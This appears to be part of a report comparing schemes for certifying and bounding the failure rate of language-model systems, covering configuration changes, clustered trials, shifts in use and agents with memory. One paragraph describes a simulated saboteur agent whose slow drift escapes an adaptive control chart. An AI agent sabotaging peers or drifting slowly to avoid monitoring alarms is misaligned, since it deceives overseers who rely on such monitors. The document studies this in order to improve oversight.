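Several groups have proposed ways to turn test results into a formal claim about a language-model system. These methods differ most in how they handle changes to the system.

| Proposal | What it covers | How long it lasts | What triggers reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | The exact system configuration in service, for stated failures and operating conditions | While those conditions stay materially unchanged | A change to a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow |
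| Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* | A named property, with the behaviours that a laboratory verified | No stated period | Rules left to future work |
| Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues | An estimated chance of failure-free operation, with no formal certificate | A stated number of future tasks | A change of model or operational profile would need a new estimate |
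| Zhao | A bound on the failure rate for specified users | Until a review date | A material change to the service, users, operational profile, marking scheme or judge |

Pan and colleagues draw their proposal as a triangle whose corners are a failure definition, an operational envelope and documented evidence. The envelope describes the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim holds. If any part of the configuration changes materially, the operator records the change and retests the parts it affects. This is sound advice for a team that controls its own system, though people may disagree about which changes are material. Testing before and after a small prompt edit can help settle whether the edit was material, at least for the behaviour the probes cover.

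An operator of a hosted model can't follow a rule that depends on knowing when the model has changed, because the provider may not announce changes. The triggers in Zhao's scheme have the same problem. For these operators, the certificate depends on a change detector, so the reliability claim should include which changes the detector can find, how quickly it can find them, and what happens to the service after an alarm.

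Bena and colleagues want certificates to cover properties such as security and readability, which ordinary accuracy tests neglect. A certification authority draws up a map of the behaviours compatible with the property. An accredited laboratory then collects evidence, where it can, about how developers trained and adapted the model, how it responds to prompts, and what it produces. The certificate contains the map and the behaviours the laboratory verified, so another laboratory can repeat the process.

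One of their trials shows why such a certificate may not support a reliability claim. They asked code-writing models for files that control how a program runs on a server, and checked whether each file contained three mandatory security settings. Each model had ten attempts per prompt, and one secure file was enough to pass. On one prompt, CodeLlama passed although only one of its ten files had all three settings. That may be acceptable if software checks every file and discards the insecure ones, but the pass would be dangerously misleading if the operator installs the first file it gets. A newer model, Qwen3-Coder, included all the mandatory settings every time.

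HIP-LLM is closest to the standard definition of reliability, because it predicts failure-free operation and includes the operational profile. It divides the work into domains and subdomains, so that results on Python programming can inform an estimate for C++ but not one for law. It also allows assessors to disagree, before testing, about how reliable the system is likely to be. As a much simplified example, suppose a system has passed all of its 1,000 trials, and assessors want to estimate its chance of completing the next 100 tasks without a failure. An assessor who initially treated every failure rate as equally likely would estimate 91%, while one who initially favoured rates near 50% (a Beta(2, 2) prior) would estimate 83%. HIP-LLM reports a range of such estimates instead of choosing one initial assumption.

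None of the four gives the operator a permanent score for a model. Zhao's record is the most complete, because it names the users, the threshold, the review date and the changes that would end the claim early, but it is an illustration with invented figures. An operator writing a claim today could reasonably combine Zhao's record with Pan and colleagues' rule that evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested.

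### When the trials are not independent

The figure of 2,995 assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose they came from 599 customers who each asked five questions. If one customer's unusual account confuses the assistant, it may get all five answers wrong. In the worst case, each customer's five answers succeed or fail together, and the operator effectively has only 599 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.5%, five times the original claim.

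A test without failures can't show how strongly failures cluster, so the operator has to make an assumption, use evidence from earlier tests, or take the cautious bound. Zhao recommends recording which trials shared a conversation, customer, incident, set of retrieved documents or server, so that the analysis can account for the links. Drawing one question from each of 2,995 customers would remove clustering by conversation and customer, but a single faulty server could still affect many of the trials at once.

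There are real figures for self-driving cars, because companies testing them in California report every time a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of these events from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's rate of these events appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero.

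The same data show why a log of failures should be kept with a record of use. Waymo had the most events of the four companies, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had only 58 events, but its rate was 0.593 per thousand miles. Pan and colleagues say that comparable records for AI agents, which would include hours worked or tool calls made, are still missing.

### When use shifts

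A reliability claim can stop being valid even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose questions about inheritance tax made up 1% of the operational profile when the operator ran its 2,995 successful trials. Only about 30 trials would have covered that subject, and 30 successes rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. If a new law raises the share of these questions to 20%, they alone could produce a failure rate of 0.2 × 9.5% = 1.9% across the whole service.

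Fixed probes can't detect this, because the system would answer them all as before. The operator also has to monitor the mix of requests, and the claim should state how far that mix can shift before a new assessment is needed. If the operator has recorded the subject of each trial, it can recalculate the bound for the new mix straight away. In this example, the operator would find that the evidence no longer supports the 0.1% claim and that the next tests should concentrate on inheritance tax.

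### Agents that keep changing

A reliability claim is harder to support for an agent with memory, because its past actions affect its later behaviour. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude such systems from HIP-LLM, which assumes that every task begins in a new session with no memory of earlier tasks. Zhao also leaves a full treatment of agents to later work. For agents, the unit of assessment may have to be a whole assignment, including the intermediate actions, and the operational profile has to include the state of the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings.

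An operator also cannot rely on a moving baseline to show when evidence is out of date, because the baseline can adapt to gradual change, and the operator could go on making a reliability claim long after it stopped being true. Helm and colleagues planted a saboteur among their five simulated agents. From step 400, it increasingly answered the others with a fixed phrase instead of information, until it did so 75% of the time. The control chart raised repeated alarms when this change took 10 steps. When it took 800, the chart's limits shifted with the behaviour and it raised few alarms, even though the other agents' accuracy fell and settled at a lower level.

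Pan and colleagues propose treating every lasting change a system makes to itself as a repair. The operator gives the changed system a new version number, has someone independent test it, and compares the failure rates before and after. A person should also approve any consequential change. This could work for an agent that revises its own instructions once a month, but it is much less practical for one that writes a new memory after every conversation, since each version would be replaced before anyone could finish testing it.

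For those agents, the operator can make a claim about a period instead of a version. Suppose the operator draws 100 conversations at random each day for 30 days, has people mark them, and finds no failures. If the outcomes are independent, the average failure rate over the month was at most 0.1% at 95% confidence, even if the rate differed from day to day. The claim describes that month, and applies to the next one only if the agent and its users don't change much. The average can also hide a bad day. If the agent failed on 2% of conversations on one day and never on the others, that day's sample of 100 would have a 13% chance of containing no failures.
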